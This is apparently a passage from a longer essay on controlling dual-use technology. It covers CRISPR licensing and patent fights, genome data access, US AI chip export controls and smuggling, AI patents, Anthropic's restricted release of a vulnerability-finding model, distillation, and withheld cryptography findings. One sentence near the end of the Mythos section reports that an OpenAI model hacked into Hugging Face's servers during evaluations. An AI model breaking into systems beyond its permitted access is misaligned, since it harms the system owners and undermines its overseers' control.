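The main American dispute is about who first invented CRISPR-Cas9 editing for eukaryotic cells, the kind found in plants and animals, including people. The Broad had it working by 5 October 2012. To win, Doudna and Charpentier's side had to prove that before then it had a complete idea that a scientist of ordinary skill could have put into practice without extensive research. The patent office's appeal board ruled for the Broad in 2022. In May 2025 a federal court found that the board had applied the wrong test and sent the case back. IPWatchdog's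 *PTAB Upholds Priority Win for Broad Institute in CRISPR Patent Case* (2026) reports that the board ruled for the Broad again on 26 March 2026, concluding that the other side's scientists were still working out important parts of the invention after the Broad had finished.

The losing side had nine weeks to appeal. Two other companies, ToolGen and Sigma-Aldrich, also claim the same invention, and the patent office has put their cases on hold. The law firm WSGR thinks settling who owns the rights could take several more years. It adds that a successful applicant may get extra years of patent protection to make up for time lost in these proceedings, so control of CRISPR could last well beyond 2033 if one of the Broad's rivals wins.

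A ban can hold even when two rivals have patents covering the same tool, because a user needs permission from both and either can refuse. In December 2023 the drug company Vertex bought a licence from Editas for the first approved CRISPR treatment, although Vertex's partner already had rights from Charpentier. Bans fail more easily when rivals own different tools for the same job, because a user can go to the owner with the loosest terms. Two other gene-editing tools, zinc finger nucleases and TALENs, were available before CRISPR. But the Broad also licenses several newer ones, including Cas12, base editing and prime editing, so a company that avoids Cas9 may still need the Broad's permission.

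The Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture* describes how the institute and the seed company Pioneer, now part of Corteva, began to license their patents together for use in farming. Their joint licence keeps the bans on gene drives, sterile seeds and tobacco products. Unlike the aircraft pool of 1917, it left the owners some control over how others used the technology.

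By 2026 the Broad had granted more than 200 non-exclusive licences for gene editing. It still refuses to license human germline editing. For human treatments it still favours exclusive rights, because it thinks companies would not otherwise invest enough to make the treatments safe and effective, an argument similar to the one Kitch made for patents in general. After an initial period, though, another company can apply to work on a particular gene. The Broad may license that company unless the first licensee shows within a fixed time that it is already working on the gene or commits money to it.

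### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited with CRISPR when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter cells. By then, the Broad's licences had banned germline editing for four years.

Those bans were promises by companies such as Editas, and He Jiankui had made no such promise. The Broad's American patents did not apply to work in China. To sue him there, it would have needed a Chinese patent that covered his work and a reason to suspect him, and he had kept the pregnancy secret. By the time of his announcement, a lawsuit could not have undone what he had done. The case does not show a licensee breaking its word, so ethical licences may still work well on the companies that sign them. But the people most likely to ignore a scientific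 consensus are also unlikely to ask for a licence.

There had been some warning. Guerrini and her colleagues had noted that another Chinese team was already putting an HIV-resistant version of CCR5 into human embryos, though only ones that could not develop into babies.

A Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting edited human embryos a specific crime. Both measures also came too late for the twins, but a criminal law applies to everyone in the country, whether or not they have signed a licence.

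### Two studies of the human genome

Owners of genetic knowledge can also affect how fast others work. Some of the best evidence comes from the race to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project made its results freely available online. Its private rival, Celera, sequenced some genes first and controlled that data by contract. Academics could see the data for free but could not pass it on, and companies had to pay. Celera's control over a gene ended when the public project sequenced the same gene. This had happened for every gene by 2003, so Celera's control lasted about two years at most.

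Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes Celera had controlled with genes that had been public from the start. She found that Celera's control reduced later research and product development, such as new diagnostic tests, by about 20 to 30 percent. The gap was still there in 2009, years after Celera's genes had become public. Because those genes might have been less interesting to begin with, Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased after they became public.

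In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) studied ordinary patents on genes. They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in failed ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are stricter than others, so luck partly determines whether similar applications succeed. On average, the patents had no important effect on later scientific papers, clinical trials or diagnostic tests.

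Both results can be right because Celera restricted access to its data, whereas researchers could read about a gene in a patent application whether or not the patent was granted. University scientists also often ignore patents, and owners seldom sue them. Scientists had to accept Celera's terms before seeing its data, and companies that wanted to develop a test had to negotiate with Celera first. Williams's estimate of 20 to 30 percent also concerns particular genes, so if some scientists avoided Celera's genes and studied others, genetic research as a whole slowed by less.

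AT&T's patents did hold other inventors back, so the result for gene patents does not apply to every technology. But an owner who wants to slow research can probably do more by withholding information than by patenting it. Controlling access also makes safety conditions easier to impose, because everyone has to agree to the terms before starting work. Celera used its control over access to protect its sales, and lost that control as soon as the public project had sequenced the same genes.

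## Control of advanced chips, 2022 to 2026

He Jiankui could edit embryos without a licence because the knowledge and materials were easy to get. Training a leading AI model, by contrast, requires tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Since October 2022 the US government has used this bottleneck to restrict what China can buy. Chinese developers have far less computing power than their American rivals, probably in part because of the controls, but the best Chinese models are only months behind.

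### From a design to a working chip

Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it pays TSMC to make the chips it designs. TSMC builds up many layers of tiny circuits on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines then etch the pattern into the surface or add material. The finest layers need ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. A factory with only DUV machines can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips.

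The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside it, and joining the two takes another specialised process. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that chip manufacturing, memory production and this joining step have all had trouble keeping up with demand. A country that wants to replace Nvidia's chips therefore has to replace the work of several companies, and a shortage of any one part limits how many chips it can make.

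AI methods are much easier to copy than EUV lithography. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Arbel and Tokson explain that these methods spread through published papers, access to finished models and researchers who change employers. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Competitors still learned that the approach was worth pursuing, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Leads in EUV lithography have lasted for decades, which Arbel and Tokson attribute to industrial capacity, enormous investment and manufacturing knowledge that people learn mainly by doing the work.

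If a chip takes 1,000 steps to make and each step goes right 99.9 percent of the time, 37 percent of the chips will work. If the success rate per step rises to 99.99 percent, 90 percent of them will. An engineer who has read everything published about chipmaking still has to find the hundreds of small adjustments that raise a factory's share of working chips from 37 to 90 percent.

### The controls and their reversals

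The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that they covered advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. American export law can also reach foreign factories that use American technology, so TSMC may need an American licence to make an advanced chip for a Chinese customer. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China.

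The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the controls since then, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), as expanding "in fits and starts":

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for sending the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Limits on the slower chips Nvidia had designed to fit the first rules, and on sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Tighter |
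| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter, but the government announced in May that it would not enforce the rule |
| April to July 2025 | A halt to sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, then a promise of licences | Tighter, then looser |
| November 2025 | A one-year suspension of a rule against companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms | Looser |
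| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval of Nvidia's more powerful H200 for China | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, and licences for five more countries | Tighter |

In December 2025, after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China, with the United States taking 25 percent of the sales. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government then restricted imports because it wanted to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, while several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the waiting chips had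 roughly as much computing power as SpaceXAI was using in December 2025. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals mainly with rented computing. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a significant amount at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. In December 2025, OpenAI was using more than 2,000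 times as much computing power as the threshold.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a website displays. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless an American company will own the chips and the seller reports the shipment.

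The controls still have gaps, and Congress may tighten them again within weeks. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) points out that sellers need no licence to supply Chinese firms inside the United States. McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year, including a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China. Another would stop ASML from selling China its immersion DUV machines, the most advanced ones China can still buy.

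### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimates that China has only about 5 percent of the world's computing power, not counting smuggled and rented chips. Chinese factories cannot yet fill the gap. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in making the controls look effective, and Huawei's output has probably grown since. But even several times that number would have been fewer chips than OpenAI alone was using by December 2025.

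The models are much closer. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag of open-weight models, three to ten months, is another rough guide. These figures provide no evidence that the gap has widened since the controls began, and it may have narrowed.

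The controls may still have had an effect, since Chinese labs might have caught up completely without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was chip bans, not money. Chinese developers still have chips they bought before each round of rules. American labs also complain that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, which would narrow the gap even if China had few chips.

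Arbel and Tokson suggest another reason for the short gap. Before o1, much of the American lead came from having the chips, data and money to train at the largest scale. Once o1 showed that a model could do much better by reasoning for longer, the competition depended more on finding good algorithms, and Chinese labs could contribute ideas of their own.

The gap in months may also understate the effect of having fewer chips. Besides training models, labs use chips to test ideas and run finished models. If two labs have equally good models but one can run a million copies and the other only a hundred thousand, the first can serve more customers and assign more copies to research. This difference will probably matter more as AI does a growing share of AI research. The controls could therefore slow China more in 2027 than they did in 2024, if Washington can enforce them.

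### The ways around

SMIC makes the chips Huawei designs. It has no EUV machines and relies on repeated exposures with older ones. Huawei also seems to have had some help from abroad. In 2024 researchers took apart one of its AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC, which was not supposed to supply Huawei. McGuire reports that restrictions barring Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung were poorly enforced until the November 2026 rule restored them.

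The controls have also helped Huawei by keeping out Nvidia, its best competitor. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that they may be giving Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, a large market, which subsidies never could. Sales in a market of that size would pay for a lot of learning. However, the two companies can sell only what SMIC can make, and China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022.

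Smuggling seems to have brought far more chips into China than Huawei made in 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, says restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is roughly a million H100s. Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million in December 2025. The comparison is rough because the Chinese total is spread over many companies, and newer chips use more power but also do more work.

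SemiAnalysis's public evidence comes from trade statistics. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Taiwan records where it sends the goods, while China records where they were made, so a server shipped through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The average server from Malaysia or Indonesia costs $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that these servers contain AI chips. Nanos and his colleagues estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The exact totals call for some caution because the category also includes unrestricted servers and SemiAnalysis sells this kind of data.

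Nvidia no longer disputes that its chips are being smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators repeatedly asked him how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation, but he did not give a number.

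Megaspeed shows how hard it is to check a buyer. McGuire writes that it became an approved Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singapore company and about three weeks after Washington banned sales to Chinese-owned firms abroad. It had no customers then and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later signed Alibaba as a customer and raised billions of dollars to buy chips. Sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singapore company. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. Huang said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

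Renting let engineers use computers abroad without leaving home. The French dye makers had to move to Basel with their equipment, but a programmer in Hangzhou can use a data centre in Malaysia over the internet. The November rule seems to have disrupted the rental business quickly. Nanos and his colleagues cite reports that data centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans. But they say Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

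Chinese labs have also learned to use less computing power. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in about two months. The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for China, with slower connections between chips, and DeepSeek's engineers rewrote much of their software to reduce the time the chips spent waiting for one another. Like Trevithick's engine, these improvements may have come sooner because of a restriction. Arbel and Tokson think the pressure to save computing power gives Chinese labs an advantage with customers who care about cost. American labs can benefit too, because DeepSeek published its methods and labs with far more chips could then use them. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

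Releasing open-weight models may be partly a response to the shortage. A company that can't get enough chips to serve customers worldwide can let them run its models on their own hardware, and still build a reputation and influence the software that other people write. But the shortage is unlikely to be the only reason, since Meta released open models when it had plenty of chips. The releases give near-frontier models to people whom neither government controls, and nobody can take the models back.

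### Whether the controls eased the race

Supporters can make a reasonable safety case for the controls. In the race model by Armstrong and his colleagues, the leader takes more care when it is further ahead. If American labs are only three months ahead, they can't stop for six months to test a dangerous model without losing first place. Controls that lengthened the lead to a year would allow that pause. A slowdown would also be easier to arrange among a few companies under one government than between companies in two rival countries. A person can support the controls for these reasons without wanting to race. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked Nvidia's sales to China but also called for the United States to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", as Hendrix (2026) records in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking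 Committee*.

This case depends on American labs and officials being willing to give up some of the lead for safety, and so far there is little sign that they are. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, told the same hearing that "losing this race is not an option". When the November rule came out, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said it would help protect America's lead in the AI race, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Arbel and Tokson quote Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and cite Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. Officials who think this way will want to stay ahead however long the lead gets.

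The controls do not directly slow American labs and may have helped them go faster. When chips are scarce, every chip that China doesn't get is available to someone else. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) required exporters to certify that their sales to China would not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips.

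The American labs also compete with one another. In Gan's model, removing one lab from a race of four lowers the hurdle for a month's delay only from 10.6 to 8.3 percentage points of hazard, still far above the hurdle under a common rule. The controls may have lowered it by less, since the Chinese labs are still in the race.

Critics think the controls make the race with China worse. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's efforts to protect itself as a threat. They also warn that talk of a race can create one, because each side takes the other's investment as proof that it was right to hurry. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, the United States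 risks provoking a competitor that might otherwise have been content to follow. Chinese companies are clearly competing hard for customers, but that does not show that the Chinese state wants to reach superintelligence first.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 is probably the best evidence for the critics. Chinese companies were short of computing power, yet Beijing held up 600,000 chips that would have helped them. It would have had less reason to do that if it had expected to be able to buy American chips for the next twenty years. The Soviet Union likewise went to great expense to find its own uranium when the United States tried to buy up the world's supply. In the short run, though, Beijing's choice slows Chinese AI further, so American controls can reduce China's ability to compete even as they strengthen its determination to do so.

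The controls may still be useful in bargaining. Trump eased the H200 rule after a summit with Xi, so chips are already part of the negotiations between the two governments. The United States could offer more chips in return for limits on dangerous training that both sides could check. But the offer becomes less valuable as Huawei's chips improve, and China may doubt that it will last, because Washington has changed the rules so often.

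### Nvidia's incentives and a government's options

Nvidia has little reason to slow its customers. It already sells about as many AI chips as its suppliers can support, although a company with few competitors can sometimes earn more by selling less at a higher price. Many of its orders come from racing, because labs buy more chips when they fear falling behind. If the leading labs agreed to cut capability research in half, Nvidia could lose billions of dollars in sales. Nvidia could write safety conditions into its contracts, as the Broad Institute does with CRISPR licences, but a lab that disliked them could turn to Google's chips.

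Nvidia chief Jensen Huang has argued for years for more chip sales. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He told the Senate in December that America must win the global AI race, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He may sincerely believe both claims, but they also serve the commercial interests of Nvidia, which sells chips to competitors in that race.

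A government doesn't need to sell chips, so it could ask for more in return for them. The American rules already show how much detail it can demand:

- **Quantity.** The January 2026 rule limited shipments of each chip to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States. A similar cap could limit how fast any lab adds computing power.
- **Use.** Exporters had to list the people who would use the chips remotely from China and several other countries. A government could also require labs to report large training runs before they start.
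- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory had to check a sample from each shipment of chips. A government could let a lab buy more chips only after outside experts had tested its latest model.
- **Security.** The AI Diffusion Rule would have given countries better access to large numbers of chips if they accepted certain safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

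The conditions in the January rule mostly protect American supply and keep the chips away from military and other prohibited users. None of them concerns whether a Chinese lab's models are safe. Export law doesn't cover a sale from Nvidia to an American lab, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law before the government could set conditions for OpenAI or Anthropic. Conditions on new chips would do little about the millions already in data centres, although labs that want several times more computing power each year would soon need new ones.

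The government would also have to check the answers. McGuire thinks the Megaspeed case shows the danger of leaving enforcement to private companies, which earn money from the sales they are supposed to stop. A government can have mixed motives as well. The United States took a share of the H200 sales it had allowed, so it stood to gain from approving more. An administration that could cut off any lab's chips might use that power to enforce safety rules, but also to help a favoured company or punish a critic.

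## Patents, secrecy and restricted release of AI methods and models

In the 1780s, an engine builder who wanted to match the fuel savings of James Watt's steam engine generally needed Watt's permission to use his patented separate condenser. Google holds patents on the transformer, the design behind nearly every leading language model today, but its rivals build transformers without asking permission. AI labs that want to keep an advance to themselves instead rely on secrecy or limit who can use the finished model. So far, this has kept them ahead for months rather than years.

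### What Google's patents cover

Google researchers published the transformer design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Most earlier language networks processed words one after another. A transformer can process a whole passage at once during training, so it makes much better use of many chips. Its main component, self-attention, calculates how much each word matters to each of the others. In "Anna thanked the nurse because she had stayed late", for example, the model can give "nurse" a lot of weight when it processes "she".

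Google filed its first patent application on the transformer on 23 May 2017, about three weeks before "Attention Is All You Need" came out. The original transformer had an encoder, which read the input (a French sentence, say), and a decoder, which wrote the output (the English translation). OpenAI's GPT models and many later ones have only a decoder, and people often give this as the reason these models fall outside Google's patent.

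The first claim of Google's patent *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (2020) describes a decoder with self-attention and does not mention an encoder. It does require the decoder to receive a representation of each part of the input, and lawyers could argue about whether a GPT model reading its prompt meets that condition.

Google also applied separately for patents on transformers that have no encoder. The first claim in Google's *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (2020), as filed, covers a method with these steps:

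1. Join the input and whatever output the model has already written into one sequence.
2. Run the sequence through a decoder with masked self-attention, which stops each position from using later ones.
3. Give a score to every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word.
4. Choose one token as the next piece of output, and repeat.

This is a fair description of how a GPT model writes. Patent examiners often make applicants narrow their claims, so the final versions may cover less. Google received six patents with this title between January 2023 and July 2025, according to *Etienne Pot*, Patent Leaderboard's list of one inventor's patents. Both groups of patents should expire in 2038.

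Google does not seem to have sued any AI developer over these patents. It may have been too late by the time Google could sue. The first of the six decoder-only patents was granted seven weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT and more than five years after Google first applied. The US government was also suing Google for monopolisation, so trying to shut down a popular competitor would have looked terrible. AT&T licensed the transistor cheaply for a similar reason. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, and could lose a large customer if it won a court order against it. None of this prevents Google from suing later.

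### Why AI methods are hard to own

American law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, and courts have used this rule to throw out many software patents. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), an appeals court held that applying generic machine learning in a particular setting is not enough for a patent (Bloomberg Government, *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn't Started*, 2026). Similarly, in *O'Reilly v. Morse*, the Supreme Court rejected Morse's broadest telegraph claim. A lab can patent a particular network, but probably not every use of a computer to predict the next word.

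In 2000, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues published a neural network that predicted the next word, so a patent on that idea would have expired by now. Google's 2020 patent lists earlier papers on attention, including one from March 2017 on "self-attentive" representations of sentences. Google could therefore claim its own arrangement of existing parts but not attention in general. Much of the progress since then has come from training larger models on more data. Nobody can patent the idea of using more chips to do this, although Nvidia can patent the chips themselves.

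Patents on training methods are also hard to enforce, because outsiders can't see how a closed lab trained its model and a patent owner needs some evidence before it can sue. Recent lawsuits rely partly on features that companies describe to their customers. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (2026) describes a case that Many Worlds, a patent owner, filed against OpenAI in August. Many Worlds points to search settings and text-generation controls that OpenAI makes available to users.

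Patents on AI are very common, but lawsuits over them are still rare. Bloomberg Government reports that the US patent office granted more than 32,000 patents in the main AI category in 2025, up from 426 in 2008. Patent owners filed only 53 lawsuits over patents in that category in 2025. The vast majority of completed cases ended in a settlement, a voluntary dismissal or a ruling that the patent was invalid. The patent lawyer who wrote the article expects many more suits, because smartphone makers also had a few years with little litigation before the lawsuits began.

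The Many Worlds suit was one of several against frontier labs in 2026. In July the University of Tennessee's research foundation sued Anthropic over two patents on brain-inspired computing. The Next Web's *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network patents* reports that this may be the first patent case against the company. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reports that a Texas company sued Anthropic in November over patents on attention, which sounds closer to a claim on the foundations of the field.

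None of these plaintiffs builds frontier models. AI companies do sometimes sue each other. Akin Gump's *Generative AI Companies Face Off in Patent Infringement Suit* (2023) describes FriendliAI's suit against Hugging Face over a way of grouping users' requests so that a model can process them together. But the foundation and Many Worlds are more like the owners of the Selden automobile patent, who licensed anyone who would pay. The two plaintiffs have asked for injunctions as well as money, although American courts have seldom granted injunctions to patent owners that don't sell a competing product since a Supreme Court decision in 2006. If any of these patents survive, the labs will most likely pay royalties and keep building models.

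### Buying patents to slow AI down

Some people who worry about AI have suggested using patents to slow its development. A safety group would acquire patents on important methods, then either withhold licenses or sue labs that used the methods. The history of electric lighting gives the idea some support, since bulb design improved more slowly after Edison's company began enforcing its patent. With tens of thousands of new AI patents every year, a group with enough money could probably find some that the labs infringe.

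Critics object on practical grounds that a lab can often change a method slightly so that the patent no longer covers it, and that the training methods a safety group would most want to block are the hardest to detect in use. Others dislike the tactic itself because it would copy the behaviour of "patent trolls", who buy patents only to sue people, and would make enemies of the labs that safety researchers hope to influence.

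The 2006 ruling means that a group with no product would probably get royalties rather than a ban. Frontier labs could afford the royalties more easily than small companies could, so the lawsuits might reduce the number of competitors without changing who leads. An American patent would not bind a lab in Beijing. The US government could also let its defence contractors use the patented invention, as it could with the Wright brothers' patent.

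A group that patented its inventions to slow other developers would have to publish them, which could help those developers. Labs that feared patent lawsuits would have a reason to publish less about their models, including details that outside safety researchers need.

Google could do more with its transformer patents than any safety group could with patents it bought. It could offer cheap licences with safety conditions, as the Broad Institute does for gene editing. But Google is racing too, and its rivals would suspect that the conditions were meant to help it win.

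### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Companies now usually protect training methods by keeping them secret, but this seldom works for long. DeepSeek, for example, released a rival model soon after OpenAI released o1. The law offers only limited help when employees take secrets to a competitor. Bloomberg Government cites a case that a company lost because it had not identified its alleged trade secrets clearly enough.

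A lab can also keep a finished model from the public, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains that Anthropic gave access only to trusted partners, who used the model to strengthen their defences. Criminals could use the same ability to break into systems. A head start lets defenders fix flaws first, so it is worth something even if attackers get an equally good model later.

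Other labs had similar abilities within months. Just Security puts OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the same class as Mythos. OpenAI also limited that model's initial release to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. By September, OpenAI's next model, Astra, had reached what the company calls a "critical" level of cyber capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

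Open-weight models take a little longer to catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimates that they were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in cyber skills in 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026.

Anthropic's partners had some time to fix their software, but everyone else needed longer. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The letter also said AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). But after a flaw is found, somebody still has to write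 the repair, and every hospital that uses the software has to install it.

The limited release also gave Anthropic a good deal of power, since it decided whose software would benefit first. A small utility with old computers might have needed the help more than a large technology company. The US government in turn had power over Anthropic, and for 18 days imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a more restricted model.

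There is little sign that any of this slowed the race. Restricting a release delays public access to a model, but the lab can keep using it and building the next one. Restricted release also does not prevent accidents inside the lab. During evaluations in 2026, an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner.

### How distillation shortens a lead

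A second reason for limiting access to Mythos, according to Just Security, is that competitors could have copied its abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. This training is much cheaper because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the slow work of discovering which training produces good answers, though the copier must also pay for the questions.

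Labs often use distillation for ordinary purposes, such as making small, cheap models from their own large ones. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published information in 2026 about Chinese labs using deceptive methods to distill models on an industrial scale. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable while developing its Kimi K3 model. Distillation copies skills more reliably than safeguards. A closed lab can detect and block dangerous requests to its own model, but not to a distilled model running on somebody else's computer.

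Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading American AI companies, told Congress that distillation had helped cut American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. The group's members have an interest in blaming copying, and Chinese labs have also found good methods of their own, so distillation probably explains only part of the change.

An AI lab loses part of its lead whenever it sells access to its best model, because rivals can distil the model by training their own on its outputs. Boulton and Watt could sell a mine the use of a steam engine without making it much easier for the mine to design a better one. Suppose a rival would need 12 months to match a model by itself, but only 4 months once it can distil the model. A lab that releases the model immediately has a lead of 4 months. If it restricts access for 6 months first, its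 lead is 10 months, but it gives up half a year of sales to the public.

Restricting a model's release works only if no other lab releases an equally good model in the meantime, because a copier can use whichever one is available. Several labs would therefore have to hold back together. Just Security warns that such an agreement might count as an illegal restraint on output. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have not even discussed how to counter distillation, because they fear breaking antitrust law.

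### The withheld cryptography findings

Labs can also withhold what their models discover, but Anthropic published its first important findings about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July 2026, *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two results that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing was ideal for finding weaknesses in new "post-quantum" methods, designed to resist future quantum computers, because the world was already replacing its older encryption with them.

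Anthropic was more careful with its next results, which concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the leading post-quantum methods. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, and Goldwasser both say that Anthropic shared the results privately in November before publishing them on the 30th. The results describe an attack that would need a quantum computer far beyond anything that exists.

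The third set of findings is still secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the official US post-quantum standards. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

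Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts the case for careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside a few labs or one country, so a pause would not stop an adversary from making the same discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but two of the labs found weaknesses independently, which supports her second point.

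Her argument leaves a good case for withholding the details for a while. A bank can't change its encryption overnight, and publishing a method of attack would help criminals immediately. But it is hard to keep a secret while warning people about it. Knodel describes about ten days of rumours that made the danger sound much worse than it was, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Other researchers also learn from the official warning that there is something to find, much as the Soviet Union learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work.

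### Whether the time went to defence

The table compares how long these forms of control have lasted.

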